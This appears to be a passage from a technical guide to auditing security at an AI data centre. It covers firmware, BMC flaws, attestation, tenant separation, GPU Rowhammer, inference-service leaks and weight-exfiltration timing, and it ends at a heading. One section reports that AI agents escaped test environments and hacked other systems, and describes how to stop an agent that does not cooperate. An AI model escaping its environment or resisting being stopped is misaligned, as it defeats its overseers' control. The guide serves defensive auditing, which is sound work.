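Before equipment leaves, the operator has to clear the memory in BMCs and switches as well as the drives, because that memory may contain passwords, certificates and a map of the network. The auditor can test this by starting a server that is awaiting collection and checking whether an administrator's account still works. The operator should also remove each departing device from its list of trusted machines.

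### Why firmware needs its own checks

Firmware is software stored in a hardware component that makes the component work. Guo and Tomlinson rank firmware threats among the most serious an AI data centre faces, because firmware runs beneath the operating system and can bypass many ordinary security tools. Reinstalling the operating system rewrites a disk, but a server's boot firmware is usually stored in a memory chip on the motherboard. An operator that reinstalls every server after a break-in may therefore fail to remove the intruder.

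| Component | What its firmware does | What an intruder could do | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC | Controls power, boot settings and updates | Take over the server, even when it is off | Version, accounts, network settings |
| UEFI boot firmware | Starts the hardware and loads the operating system | Run code before security software starts | Secure boot, list of banned programs, changes to boot settings |
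| Network card | Moves data between memory and the network | Copy or alter traffic | Version, fingerprint, who can update it |
| Accelerator | Manages the chip's memory and jobs | Read or change weights in use | Signature checking, memory error correction |
| Switch | Directs traffic between machines | Copy traffic, or join networks that should be separate | Version; settings compared with the approved copy |

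UEFI (Unified Extensible Firmware Interface) is the standard for the software that starts a modern computer. The list includes error correction in accelerators because of an experiment at the University of Toronto. Researchers there cut a model's accuracy from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent by flipping a single bit in an accelerator's memory, according to Osborne.

NVIDIA and the firmware-security company Eclypsium demonstrated how compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security tools detecting it (Garland, 2026, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*). *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reported that compromising any one component could let attackers change a model's weights. A chatbot could then give users dangerous answers (Lyngaas, 2026, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers,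 research shows*). Eclypsium sells products that look for this kind of tampering, so it has a reason to exaggerate the risk. NVIDIA has less reason to exaggerate weaknesses in equipment it sells, although it also promotes its own security features.

Attackers have already exploited a flaw in MegaRAC, BMC software from AMI that server manufacturers build into their own products. Eclypsium disclosed the flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in March 2025. The software used information that a sender could forge to check whether a request was legitimate, so an outsider could skip the login. Someone who could reach the BMC over a network could then control the server without a password.

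CISA (2025) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, it was the first BMC flaw on that list. Its entry in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, gives a deadline of 16 July 2025, three weeks after the listing, to apply the supplier's fix or stop using the product.

AMI corrected its software, but each server manufacturer then had to include the correction in its own firmware, and operators had to install that firmware on every server. To check the installation at the example site, the auditor asks the server manufacturer which firmware version first included the correction and reads the installed version from all 1,250 BMCs. The asset list should name the company that wrote the BMC software as well as the server brand. Otherwise, the operator may not realise that a warning about MegaRAC applies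 to its servers.

BMC flaws are also common on internal networks. In August 2026, the security company runZero scanned more than 120,000 BMCs on such networks and found at least one critical flaw in 29 per cent of them, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. An AI data centre is likely to have either almost none or almost all of its BMCs affected, because it buys thousands of identical servers and runs the same firmware on them.

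### Secure boot and attestation

Secure boot stops a server from starting software that its owner has not approved. The boot firmware checks the digital signature on each program before running it, and blocks any program that lacks a trusted signature or is on a list of banned programs. The auditor should check whether secure boot is on, who can change the trusted keys, and when the list of banned programs was last updated.

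Auditors can easily overlook whether a server's list of banned programs is up to date. CERT/CC's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) describes several properly signed programs with flaws that let an attacker run other code before the operating system started. Their signatures were still valid, so servers continued to accept them until administrators added them to the banned list.

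Attestation lets a second computer check what a server has started. It normally works like this:

1. The server contains a root of trust, a small component that attackers should be unable to alter. It holds a secret signing key, and a certificate links that key to the manufacturer.
2. Before each program starts, the program before it computes a fingerprint of the new one and adds it to a protected register. The register's new value is R′ = H(R ‖ m), where R is the old value, m is the program's fingerprint, H is a function that produces fingerprints, and ‖ means placing one after the other. Changing any program, or the order in which they start, changes the final value.
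3. Another computer, the verifier, sends the server a random number. The root of trust signs a report that contains this number and the register's value. The number prevents an attacker from sending a recording of an old report.
4. The verifier checks the signature, the certificate and the random number. It then compares the fingerprints with reference values, which are those of the approved versions.
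5. If everything matches, the server may join the cluster or receive the key to a model. If not, it stays out until someone has investigated.

The auditor should ask where the reference values come from. An operator that copies them from one of its own running servers will approve malicious firmware if that server was already infected. Values signed by the manufacturer are safer. The model owner may also want to run its own verifier, because one of the operator's administrators who can edit the reference values can make any server pass.

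To test on the spare rack whether a mismatch has any effect, the auditor installs a genuine but outdated firmware version and checks whether the server can still join the cluster. The auditor then switches off the verifier and restarts the server. If the server still receives a key to the weights, an attacker could bypass attestation by disabling the verifier.

### What attestation cannot show

An attestation report covers only the software that the server measured. It does not show whether someone has added a listening device to the motherboard, because such a device may not change any fingerprint. It may also omit components, such as a network card, that the manufacturer left out of the measurements. Most fingerprints are taken when a program starts, so a report can look normal even if an intruder has since taken control of that program.

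Approved firmware can also have flaws. Most server manufacturers base their boot firmware on EDK II, an open-source project. In 2026, AI models at Google and Anthropic independently found a serious error in the EDK II code that starts servers over a network. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reports that the error dates from April 2008, and that Google's engineers used it to start an unsigned operating system with secure boot still on. The faulty firmware would still match its reference value, because the manufacturer had approved it.

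The discoverers had planned to keep the flaw secret until January 2027, but AMI published the details and a fix early, according to Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026). EDK II's developers adopted a fix on 15 October. HPE's first corrected firmware was dated 11 to 13 November, and Anthropic expected the full rollout to take months, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026). As of 2 December, ThreatRoundup knew of no real attacks, but it reported that exploit code was already public. While the example operator waits for an update, it can turn off network booting where it isn't needed and keep untrusted machines off the network that provides it.

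Sometimes the checking mechanism itself is faulty. The Hacker News (2025) described two flaws in Supermicro's BMC firmware that let an altered update pass the signature check. Secure Blink described how boot firmware from several motherboard manufacturers showed a memory protection as active without having enabled it correctly. An auditor who relied on the displayed status would have recorded that protection as present. For important protections, the auditor should try the action that the protection is meant to block, using a spare machine.

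### Confidential computing

An accelerator has to decrypt weights to use them. Confidential computing, which NVIDIA promotes for shared sites, protects the decrypted data by keeping it in a part of the hardware that administrators and even the operating system should be unable to read.

At the example site, the operator would store the model owner's weights in encrypted form. When an inference server started, it would send an attestation report to a key service run by the model owner. If the report was satisfactory, the service would send the key into the protected environment, which would decrypt the weights. An administrator could still switch the server off, but should not be able to copy the model from its memory. The auditor can test this by loading a dummy model, giving an administrator full rights over the host, and asking them to find a known phrase in the host's memory.

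Confidential computing is weaker against someone who can open the server. In October 2025, academic teams published three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each used an inexpensive device, placed between a server's processor and its memory, to defeat protections in Intel or AMD processors. TEE.fail, which required less than $1,000 of equipment, also extracted keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine appear protected. TEE.fail showed that this could also undermine confidential computing on Nvidia accelerators, which relies partly on the server's processor. Intel and AMD responded that their protections were not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind.

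The operator's own staff and repair contractors are best placed to carry out such an attack, and they may be the people the model owner bought confidential computing to guard against. Confidential computing still greatly reduces what a remote intruder or an ordinary administrator can do, so the example operator should use it for the finished weights if its hardware supports it. The protection then also depends on the rack locks and the rule that two people must be present when anyone opens a rack. The key service should also accept only devices whose identities the operator recorded on delivery. Otherwise, a signing key extracted from a server elsewhere could be enough to obtain the weights.

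### The management network

If BMCs have so many flaws, the main safeguard is to keep attackers from reaching them. runZero lists affected products from HPE, Dell, Supermicro, Fujitsu and others, as well as the open-source OpenBMC, so changing brands will not solve the problem. The list also includes power equipment from Raritan, so the auditor should look for other equipment as well as servers on the management network. runZero is withholding technical details until the manufacturers have had time to fix the flaws, so an auditor cannot yet check for all of them individually.

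| Safeguard | Evidence | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cables or network segment | Cable diagram, switch settings | Try to reach a BMC from a compute server, an office computer and the public service |
| No route to or from the internet | Firewall rules, list of remote connections | Scan the site's public addresses; try to reach an outside website from the management network |
| No contact between BMCs | Switch settings | Try to reach one BMC from another's network port |
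| Individual accounts | Account list from every BMC | Compare with current staff; look for shared and factory accounts |
| Strong authentication | Settings of the administrators' login server | Try to log in without the second identity check |
| Recorded sessions | Recordings that administrators cannot alter | Make a harmless change and find it in the recording |
| Patch age | Firmware version and installation date for each device | Count the days since each missing fix became available |

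runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp* warns that an intruder who controls either a server or its BMC can take over the other, which undermines the separation between networks. Contact between BMCs matters because an attacker could enter through a tenant's job, take over that server's BMC and reach the management network from there. If the switches let each BMC communicate only with the administrators' login server, the attacker should get no further than the first machine.

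Software that controls servers automatically can create another route into the management network. Ironic, part of the OpenStack cloud software, installs operating systems on physical servers. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) disclosed that a user with permission to set up a server could also send commands to its BMC. A firewall would not have stopped this, because Ironic needs access to the management network. The auditor should list every program with such access and who can give it instructions.

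Some BMCs can also reveal information about a password before anyone logs in, because of a weakness in IPMI 2.0, an old protocol for managing servers. Plumb (2026), in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management*, reported that the security company Lava had found more than 36,000 vulnerable BMCs on the public internet. BTW Media was more cautious, reporting that 24,650 of the 36,872 addresses in the scan returned information derived from a password. The researchers recovered factory-format passwords for two systems at an unnamed provider of GPUs, which later fixed the problem.

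An attacker can test guesses against that information without contacting the BMC again, so locking an account after several failed logins does not help. A password of ten random capital letters has about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ possibilities. At an assumed ten billion guesses a second, an attacker could try them all in about four hours. Trying every password of twenty random letters and digits would take longer than the age of the universe. Since the weakness is in the protocol, the best remedy is to turn IPMI off. An operator that still needs IPMI should give every BMC its own long password and keep the management network isolated.

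Averages can hide dangerous delays in patching. Suppose a BMC fix came out on 1 March, and the operator installed it on 1,200 servers on 20 March but missed the other 50. On 30 June, the average delay would be only 23 days, but those 50 servers would have gone without the fix for 121 days. An intruder needs only one of them. The auditor should ask which missing patch is the oldest and why it hasn't been installed.

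### Independent reviews of firmware

A site with 40 employees cannot inspect the source code of all the firmware it runs, and most manufacturers would not let it. To help with this, the Open Compute Project, an industry body that shares designs for data-centre equipment, launched S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement) in 2023. A manufacturer shows its code to an approved security company, which reviews it and issues a short signed report. Customers can read the report without seeing the code. It gives the firmware's version and fingerprint, the scope of the review and the flaws that remain.

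The auditor can compare the fingerprint in the report with that of the firmware on the site's devices. If they match, the review covers the code the site is running. If the operator has since installed an update, the auditor should ask the manufacturer what changed and whether anyone has reviewed it. The operator should not postpone a security fix to keep using the reviewed version.

The manufacturer chooses and pays the reviewer, a weakness the programme shares with many other audits, and reviewers can miss things. Even so, expert reviews find serious problems. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware from data centres and wrote working exploits for nine.

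An old firmware review is less reassuring now that attackers can use AI to search code for flaws, so the auditor should ask when the review took place and whether the reviewers used current AI models. If the operator can press for only one new review, it should choose the BMC firmware, because an intruder who controls a BMC can often replace other firmware in the same server.

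## Checking accounts, tenant separation and running workloads

An intruder with a valid login can reach a model without altering any firmware, so the auditor also needs to check who can log in, what each account can reach, and whether one customer's programs can read another's data.

### Accounts and administrators' rights

The operator, the landlord, the tenant, the model owner and several maintenance firms all have people with accounts at the example site. Comparing live accounts with the operator's payroll identifies people who have left the operator, but not those who have left the other organisations, such as the tenant's researchers. The operator should give every outside account an end date and ask each employer to confirm its list monthly. The auditor can pick ten outside accounts and ask the employers whether each person still needs access. Transfers within a company are easy to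 overlook because the leavers' checklist doesn't cover them. An engineer who moves from storage to customer support may still be able to read checkpoints years later.

NIST's draft *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025) sets access rights by zone. Anyone with an account may enter the access zone, but only administrators may log in to the management zone or the storage servers. Users may log in only to compute nodes that the scheduler has assigned to them. NIST also recommends that administrators use a separate, ordinary account for their own computing jobs and reach the management zone by a route that users don't share.

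| Subject | What to examine | Test |
|---|---|---|
| New accounts | Who approved each one, and with which rights | Request an account for an invented contractor |
| Multi-factor login | A list of every way to log in | Try a password alone on each, including web portals and the data transfer node |
| Resets | The help desk's instructions | Phone the help desk as an employee who has lost a phone |
| Shared accounts | Logins from two places at once | Pick a login from last month and ask who it was |
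| Administrators | How many people have full rights, and why | Try to reach the management network from a login node |
| Emergency account | Where the operator keeps the password, and who has used it | Use it with the normal login server switched off |

Multi-factor login requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. An emergency account usually bypasses it, because administrators need a way in when the login system fails. After a test login with the emergency account, the auditor should check that someone noticed the login and changed the password.

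### The intrusions of May 2020

Supercomputer users normally log in with SSH, the standard program for controlling a remote Linux machine. To avoid typing passwords, a user can create a pair of matching keys, copy the public key to every machine they use, and keep the private key secret. Users can protect the private key with a passphrase, but SSH doesn't require one.

On 11 May 2020, the University of Edinburgh reported an attack on the login nodes of ARCHER, Britain's national supercomputer. The university shut ARCHER down and reset users' SSH passwords, according to IT Security Guru's *European supercomputers hacked to mine cryptocurrency* (2020). Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks* lists similar incidents in Jülich, Dresden, Munich, Barcelona and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, and Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised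 by hackers* adds Freiburg. Dresden also shut its machine down. *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020), from Spain's cyber security institute INCIBE, counts nearly a dozen victims.

The intruders used stolen SSH logins to move from one site to the next. TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs* reports that the logins seem to have belonged to university staff in Canada, China and Poland. The intruders mined the cryptocurrency Monero, and at one site they did so only at night to avoid detection. Davenport (2026), in *An Attack on the Nation’s Supercomputers*, doubts that mining was the real purpose and suggests it may have been camouflage.

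Davenport led the response at the University of Bath, whose machine, Balena, had 400 users. He says the attack could spread so easily because researchers start on their university's machine, move up to regional and national ones, and keep accounts on as many as they can. An intruder with full control of one machine can look for unprotected private keys, then read two ordinary SSH files in each user's home directory. One lists the machines the user has connected to, and the other can give the account name and key for each.

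The first warning reached Bath's administrator late on 11 May, in an e-mail with an uninformative subject line. The team blocked outgoing connections the next evening and took Balena offline on the afternoon of 13 May, about 40 hours after the warning. Meanwhile, the university's e-mail system was marking messages about the incident as spam. Balena came back online on 22 May, although the team did not know how the intruders had gained full administrator rights. In 2026 Davenport wrote that people outside classified circles still did not know.

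Bath made everyone who had used Balena during the attack choose a new university password. Its next supercomputer has paired head nodes, which should let administrators update one while users work on the other. But Davenport still considers SSH unfit for such a hostile environment and wants a national rethink of emergency communications. ARCHER's staff had learned of the attack through a chain of contacts from Jülich through the German and British offices of the manufacturer Cray.

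*Security in HPC Centres*, an older European white paper by Nowak, Frankowski and colleagues, pointed out that linked centres may trust each other's traffic more than traffic from the internet. It also counted a private key as a second factor. The 2020 attacks exposed a weakness in that view, because an intruder can copy a key file, and the site that accepts the key cannot check whether it has a passphrase. If each of 400 users had a 1 per cent chance per year of having a key stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent.

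### Testing keys and trust between sites

The tenant's researchers at the example site probably have accounts with universities and other cloud providers too. The auditor can test how far a stolen key would get an intruder:

1. Collect every public key that the site accepts and match each to a current user. The same key under two names suggests that people are sharing it.
2. Search home directories and shared storage for private keys without passphrases. This cannot find keys on users' own computers, so the site should not rely on passphrases.
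3. Log in from an outside machine with a test account's key and nothing else. The site should ask for a second factor, even if the machine belongs to a trusted partner.
4. From a login node, try to connect onwards to the partner's machines.
5. List every program that runs with full administrator rights and compare the list with the approved one.
6. Ask the operator to cancel all the keys of one test user, and time it. Open sessions should end too.

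The fifth test should not rely on fingerprints of known malicious files. In 2020 another centre sent Bath the fingerprints of two such files, but the intruders may have recompiled them on each machine, which would have changed the fingerprints. Davenport's team instead looked for any file called ".fonts" that ran with administrator rights, since no honest user would have one.

Automated transfers can't enter a login code, so the keys they use need an exemption from that step. The operator can restrict each of these keys to one source address and one command, and the auditor can test the restriction by trying the key from another address or with another command.

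### Separating one tenant from another

Supercomputer users write or modify most of the software they run, and few are security experts. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) concluded that making all this code secure was not achievable. Their centre, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, instead configures the machine so that users cannot observe or interfere with each other. An auditor can test most of these settings with two ordinary accounts, A and B.

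| Setting | Test |
|---|---|
| Linux hides other users' processes (hidepid=2) | A starts a program with a marker word in its command; B lists all processes |
| Slurm hides other users' jobs (PrivateData) | B asks the scheduler for A's jobs and past usage |
| Only one user's jobs run on a server at a time | A uses half a server; B requests the other half |
| Users can log in only to servers running their jobs | B tries to log in to A's server |
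| Users can share files only through approved groups | A tries to make a file readable by everyone |
| Programs accept network connections only from the same user or an approved group | A starts a small server program; B tries to connect |

These settings have little effect on speed, but reserving whole servers can waste capacity. If a user needs one of a server's eight accelerators and has no other work, leaving the other seven idle costs $14 an hour. Hiding processes is useful even on reserved servers, because users still share login nodes. Hiding processes also protected the laboratory against a Slurm flaw disclosed in 2020. Support staff can lift some of the restrictions with special tools, so the auditor should check who has them.

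Cloud-style sites also separate tenants with containers or virtual machines. A container packages a program with the files it needs, but all the containers on a server share the core of the server's operating system. A virtual machine has its own operating system, which usually makes it harder for a tenant to break out. A tenant can sometimes break out without exploiting a software flaw, because the operator has given a container access to the host's disk or full administrator rights. The auditor should request such a container on the spare rack as an ordinary tenant and check whether the system blocks the request.

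InfiniBand switches can divide the fast network into partitions, so that servers in different partitions cannot communicate with each other. The auditor should try to cross from the public service to the training cluster over InfiniBand as well as Ethernet, because a firewall on one network does not filter traffic on the other. A program called the subnet manager assigns servers to partitions. Anyone who controls it can join two partitions, so only network administrators should have access to it.

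### Data left in accelerator memory

When a job ends, its data can stay in an accelerator's memory until something overwrites it. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that a program on some GPUs could read what another user's program had left in a small, fast area of memory. One AMD GPU leaked about 5.5 megabytes each time it ran a program, which added up to 181 megabytes for one question to a small language model. That was enough to reconstruct the answer closely. GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination had the flaw, while NVIDIA and Arm said theirs did not.

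An auditor can adapt the researchers' method. One test job fills the memory with a known value and ends, then a second job from another account looks for that value on the same accelerator. The test should also cover the accelerator's main memory, the server's own memory and temporary disk space. The auditor should repeat the test but kill the first job before it finishes, since a cleaning program that runs when a job ends normally may not run after a crash. Checking logs cannot replace this test, because Sorensen and Khlaaf found that the GPUs did not record reads of leftover data.

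### Rowhammer faults on GPUs

Memory chips store bits as electric charges in rows of cells. A program that rapidly and repeatedly activates one row can drain charge from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. This is called Rowhammer, and it can let one user change another user's data.

The Toronto experiment mentioned earlier, in which one flipped bit ruined a model's accuracy, was a Rowhammer attack. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes the attack, which produced only eight bit flips on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU.

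The GPU's error-correcting code, or ECC, was off in that experiment. ECC stores extra bits that let the hardware correct one wrong bit in a small block of data and detect two. According to *GPUBreach* (2026), it can slow this type of GPU by up to 10 per cent and use 6 per cent of its memory, so some operators leave it off. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) says that tenants can often switch it off themselves.

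ECC is no longer enough to protect these GPUs. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) raised the number of bit flips on the A6000 from 16 to about 114,000 per gigabyte with ECC off, and reached 378,000 per gigabyte on the A5000. With ECC on, they caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000. Each error made the GPU unusable until it was reset, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud. The researchers also gained full control of the host server. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes.

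All four vulnerable models are workstation GPUs with GDDR6 memory. The attack caused no bit flips on the newer GPUs tested, or on the one model with high-bandwidth memory, which large AI accelerators use. That is encouraging for the example site's main accelerators, but a different attack pattern might succeed. The auditor should also look for workstation GPUs in less prominent roles, such as testing or displaying results.

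NVIDIA's updated advice appears in an August bulletin from OSG (2026), a network of research computing sites. A driver update alone does not fix the problem. EGI SVG (2026), which advises European research sites on vulnerabilities, recommends against sharing GPUs between tenants.

| Setting | What the auditor verifies |
|---|---|
| Inventory | The list gives every GPU's model and memory type |
| ECC | It is on after a restart, and tenants cannot turn it off |
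| IOMMU, which limits the server memory a device can reach | It is on in the boot settings, and the operating system enforces it |
| Error monitoring | Someone responds to a simulated rise in memory errors or unexpected resets |
| Sharing | The scheduler refuses to put two tenants on one accelerator |

NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. GPUThor got past the IOMMU, but only with a rare triple-bit error that ECC failed to detect. The counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so the operator should watch how fast it rises and raise the alarm early.

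### Training clusters and inference services

Most of the tests so far suit a training cluster, where a few people run their own programs for weeks. A public inference service has many more users, but they can only send it requests.

| | Training cluster | Inference service |
|---|---|---|
| Account holders | A few dozen researchers | Thousands of outside customers |
| What they can do | Run their own code | Send text and files |
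| What separates them | Servers, network partitions, file permissions | Mostly the serving software |
| After the operator closes an account | A job may keep running for weeks | A forgotten access key may still work |
| Most useful test | Cross from one account's servers to another's | Ask for another customer's data |

Many inference customers share one copy of a model because giving each a separate server would be too expensive. A mistake in the serving software can therefore expose one customer's data to another, even if the operator has secured the servers well.

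Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, found such a mistake in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. In all 200 trials, one logged-in customer was able to restore another's saved conversation. The researchers also recovered prompts from the server's memory after it had answered. Clearing the memory reduced these traces but did not eliminate them.

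A shared cache caused another leak. The software reuses its calculations when two prompts begin with the same words, so the second answer starts sooner. An outsider could time replies over the internet to tell whether a guessed opening was already in the cache. This method can only confirm guesses, but it would work well on a standard form with only one unknown field.

Large commercial services generally use other serving software, which may not have these flaws, but the same tests apply. Account A saves a conversation, and account B requests it by its identifier. Then A sends a prompt with a random opening, and B compares the response time for that opening with the time for a new one. If the cache leaks, the operator can give each customer a separate cache, though this requires more computation.

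### The AI gateway and its logs

The gateway can enforce its rules only on traffic that passes through it, so the auditor should first try to reach the inference servers directly, from the office network and from the internet. Staff sometimes start an unofficial service for a quick experiment. On 4 July 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues counted 32,723 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, another program for running models locally. Guo and Tomlinson list poor authentication, configuration mistakes and incomplete lists of interfaces among the gateway's main weaknesses. The auditor should therefore also try cancelled access keys and old versions of the service's interface.

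Rate limits should count tokens as well as requests. If the gateway only limits each customer to 60 requests a minute, an ordinary customer sending 500 tokens per request uses 30,000 tokens a minute, while an attacker sending 100,000 per request uses six million. The limit should also apply to all of a customer's keys combined, or the customer can get around it by creating more keys. The auditor can test the limits in a quiet hour by sending long prompts from one account and checking whether a second account's answers slow down.

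Filters for harmful prompts need a fixed set of test cases, which the operator runs again after every change to the model or filter. Passing shows only that the filter stopped those cases, and a determined attacker will try different wording.

The log of prompts and answers that Guo and Tomlinson recommend can help to expose distillation attacks, but it also contains customers' secrets. The example operator could keep each request's account, time, token count and model version for a year, but delete the full text after 30 days unless an investigation needs it. Only a few named people should be able to read the text, and a separate log should record when they do.

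To find out where the text goes, the auditor can use markers like those Ibrahim and colleagues put in their prompts. The auditor sends a long random string that appears nowhere else at the site, then searches for it in the gateway's log, error reports, crash files, monitoring tools and backups. If the marker turned up in an outside company's monitoring service, that would mean customers' prompts go there too. The auditor can search again after 30 days to check whether deletion works.

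### AI agents as account holders

AI agents, which Guo and Tomlinson count among a site's insiders, need the same checks as other account holders. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters reported in December.

Each agent should have its own account. If it uses an engineer's account, it inherits rights it doesn't need, and the log can't show whether the agent or the engineer acted. The account also needs an expiry date and a named owner who can explain what the agent is for. When the owner leaves, the operator should suspend the agent until somebody else takes responsibility.

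For example, if an agent that diagnoses failed training jobs has narrow rights, it can read error logs and restart a job, but cannot read checkpoints, create accounts or change its own permissions. The auditor can test these limits by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying each forbidden action. Asking the agent to take those actions is a weaker test, because the model may refuse an action that the system would have allowed.

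The auditor can look for undeclared agents by comparing the list of declared ones with the accounts that issue commands at all hours or faster than a person could type. Some of these accounts will belong to ordinary scripts, but each should have an owner.

The operator also needs a way to stop an agent without its cooperation. If an agent issues two commands a second and its owner takes 20 minutes to respond, it could issue another 2,400 commands in that time. In a drill, the auditor picks a harmless agent and asks the night shift to stop it. Closing its account may not be enough, because jobs it has submitted, access keys it has created and other agents it has started may all remain active. The auditor should time the drill until the last of these is inactive.

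## Checking model weights, storage, network exits and monitoring

An operator can lose a model through a forgotten copy even after restricting every account correctly. The auditor therefore needs to list the copies, work out how quickly each could leave the site, and test whether anyone would notice in time to stop it.

### Every copy of the weights

The table gives reasonable rules for the example site. The auditor compares them with what the storage service, the key service and the servers actually allow.

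| Copy | Who can read it | Encryption and keys | How to detect changes | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training memory | The training job | None in use, unless the chips support confidential computing | Unexplained jumps in the training error | When the job ends |
| Checkpoints | The training job and two named researchers | Tenant's key | Fingerprint from the time of saving | After 24 hours, except one a day |
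| Backups | The backup service, without the key | Tenant's key, in a separate system | Fingerprint check after a trial restore | On a fixed date |
| Evaluation copies | The testers, until the test ends | A new key for each test | Comparison with the original | When the test ends |
| Finished model | The model owner and the release software | Model owner's key | Signature check before loading | When the owner withdraws the model |
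| Inference servers | The serving software | Key released after attestation | Comparison with the approved fingerprint | When the server leaves the service |
| Copies at other sites | The same people as at this site | Key away from both sites | Fingerprint check on arrival | With the original |

Evaluation copies are probably the easiest to forget. A team borrows the weights for a week of tests, and afterwards nobody is responsible for that copy. Operators also make smaller versions of a model to reduce running costs, and a thief would prefer the smallest one that works well. Guo and Tomlinson describe storage with hot, warm and cold tiers. The checkpoints of a cancelled run may move to the cold tier and stay there for years.

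Two searches help find unlisted copies. The auditor can list every large object or group of objects in the storage service and ask each owner what it is. The auditor can also count the machines that have read the weights. If the public service runs on 250 servers but 253 machines loaded the finished model last month, the auditor still has three machines to find.

Saving a checkpoint every hour during a 60-day training run produces 1,440 checkpoints. Each normally contains the model's weights and the training software's working figures for each weight. At an assumed 14 bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights would need 14 terabytes per checkpoint and about 20 petabytes for the whole run. Under the rule in the table, about 84 checkpoints would remain at the end. To check that deletion works, the auditor deletes a dummy checkpoint and then tries to recover it from the backups, the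 second site and the storage service's version history, which often keeps deleted objects for weeks.

Encryption protects a checkpoint from a storage administrator only if that administrator can't obtain the key. The auditor can test this by asking an administrator to try to read an encrypted dummy file. Each model should have its own key, so that one stolen key doesn't expose both the tenant's model and the model owner's. As with discarded drives, destroying the key makes any forgotten copies of the model unreadable, provided nobody has copied the key.

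The operator should keep the fingerprints in a different system from the checkpoints, because an intruder who can replace both would leave no mismatch. The auditor tests the check by changing one byte of a dummy checkpoint and trying to load it.

### How long a theft would take

The time needed to copy a model is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. Guo and Tomlinson note that AI chips increasingly use eight-bit (one-byte) numbers. At that size, a model with a trillion weights fills one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Copying it out would take about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second (Gbit/s), but about 93 days at 1 megabit a second (Mbit/s). Limiting the outgoing connection is therefore an attractive defence. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used.

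Compression weakens this defence. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a thief could shrink a model by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality. Compression for normal use is much milder because the model has to work immediately, whereas a thief can recover lost quality with some extra training. The table applies their range to a model with a trillion weights, each taking up two bytes before compression.

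| Copy | Size | At 10 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One byte per weight | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 9 days | 93 days |
| 16 times smaller than the two-byte version | 125 gigabytes | 100 seconds | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 100 times smaller than the two-byte version | 20 gigabytes | 16 seconds | 4 hours | 44 hours |

The main evidence for 16-fold compression comes from a model with only 1.5 billion weights. But Brown and colleagues also found signs that larger models are easier to compress, so an operator shouldn't count on a model's size to protect it.

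A shorter theft is also harder to catch. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance p of detection each day, so a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. If p is 1 per cent, the thief has a 39 per cent chance of completing a copy that takes 93 days, 89 per cent if it takes 12 days and 98 per cent if it takes two.

A thief may not need the whole model. If the owner adapted a public model by adding a small set of weights, only those weights are worth stealing, and copying out 10 gigabytes of them would take 22 hours at 1 Mbit/s. Half of an ordinary model has much less than half the value of the whole, but a thief can collect the rest later if the weights are no longer changing.

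Limiting each network exit separately is another weakness. Four exits at 1 Mbit/s each would cut the 93 days to 23, so the limit should apply to their combined traffic.

The hardest problem is the traffic a public service has to send. A service with a million daily users, each receiving 5,000 words a day (the figure Brown and colleagues use for text), would send 30 gigabytes a day at six bytes a word, or an average of 2.8 Mbit/s. A limit of 10 Mbit/s would leave room for busy hours, but a thief who could use all of that capacity could send out the 125-gigabyte copy in little more than a day. If each user also received a one-megabyte image every day, the images would add a terabyte a day, as much data as the whole model contains.

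In the SL5 standard, hardware enforces the bandwidth cap, so it holds even if nobody detects the theft. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and they have not settled on specific limits. Compressing the answers before they leave allows a tighter limit, since text compresses better than weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that the most capable model could also send only very short answers to a weaker model outside the limit, and the weaker model would write the full text. For the example site, a tight limit makes sense on the training cluster, which has little need to send much data out. The public service needs a looser limit and closer monitoring.

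The model owner can also put a forensic watermark in the weights, a hidden pattern that helps prove where a stolen copy came from. Brown and colleagues judge this cheap and effective. The watermark could help the owner in court, but it doesn't prevent theft.

### Testing the exits

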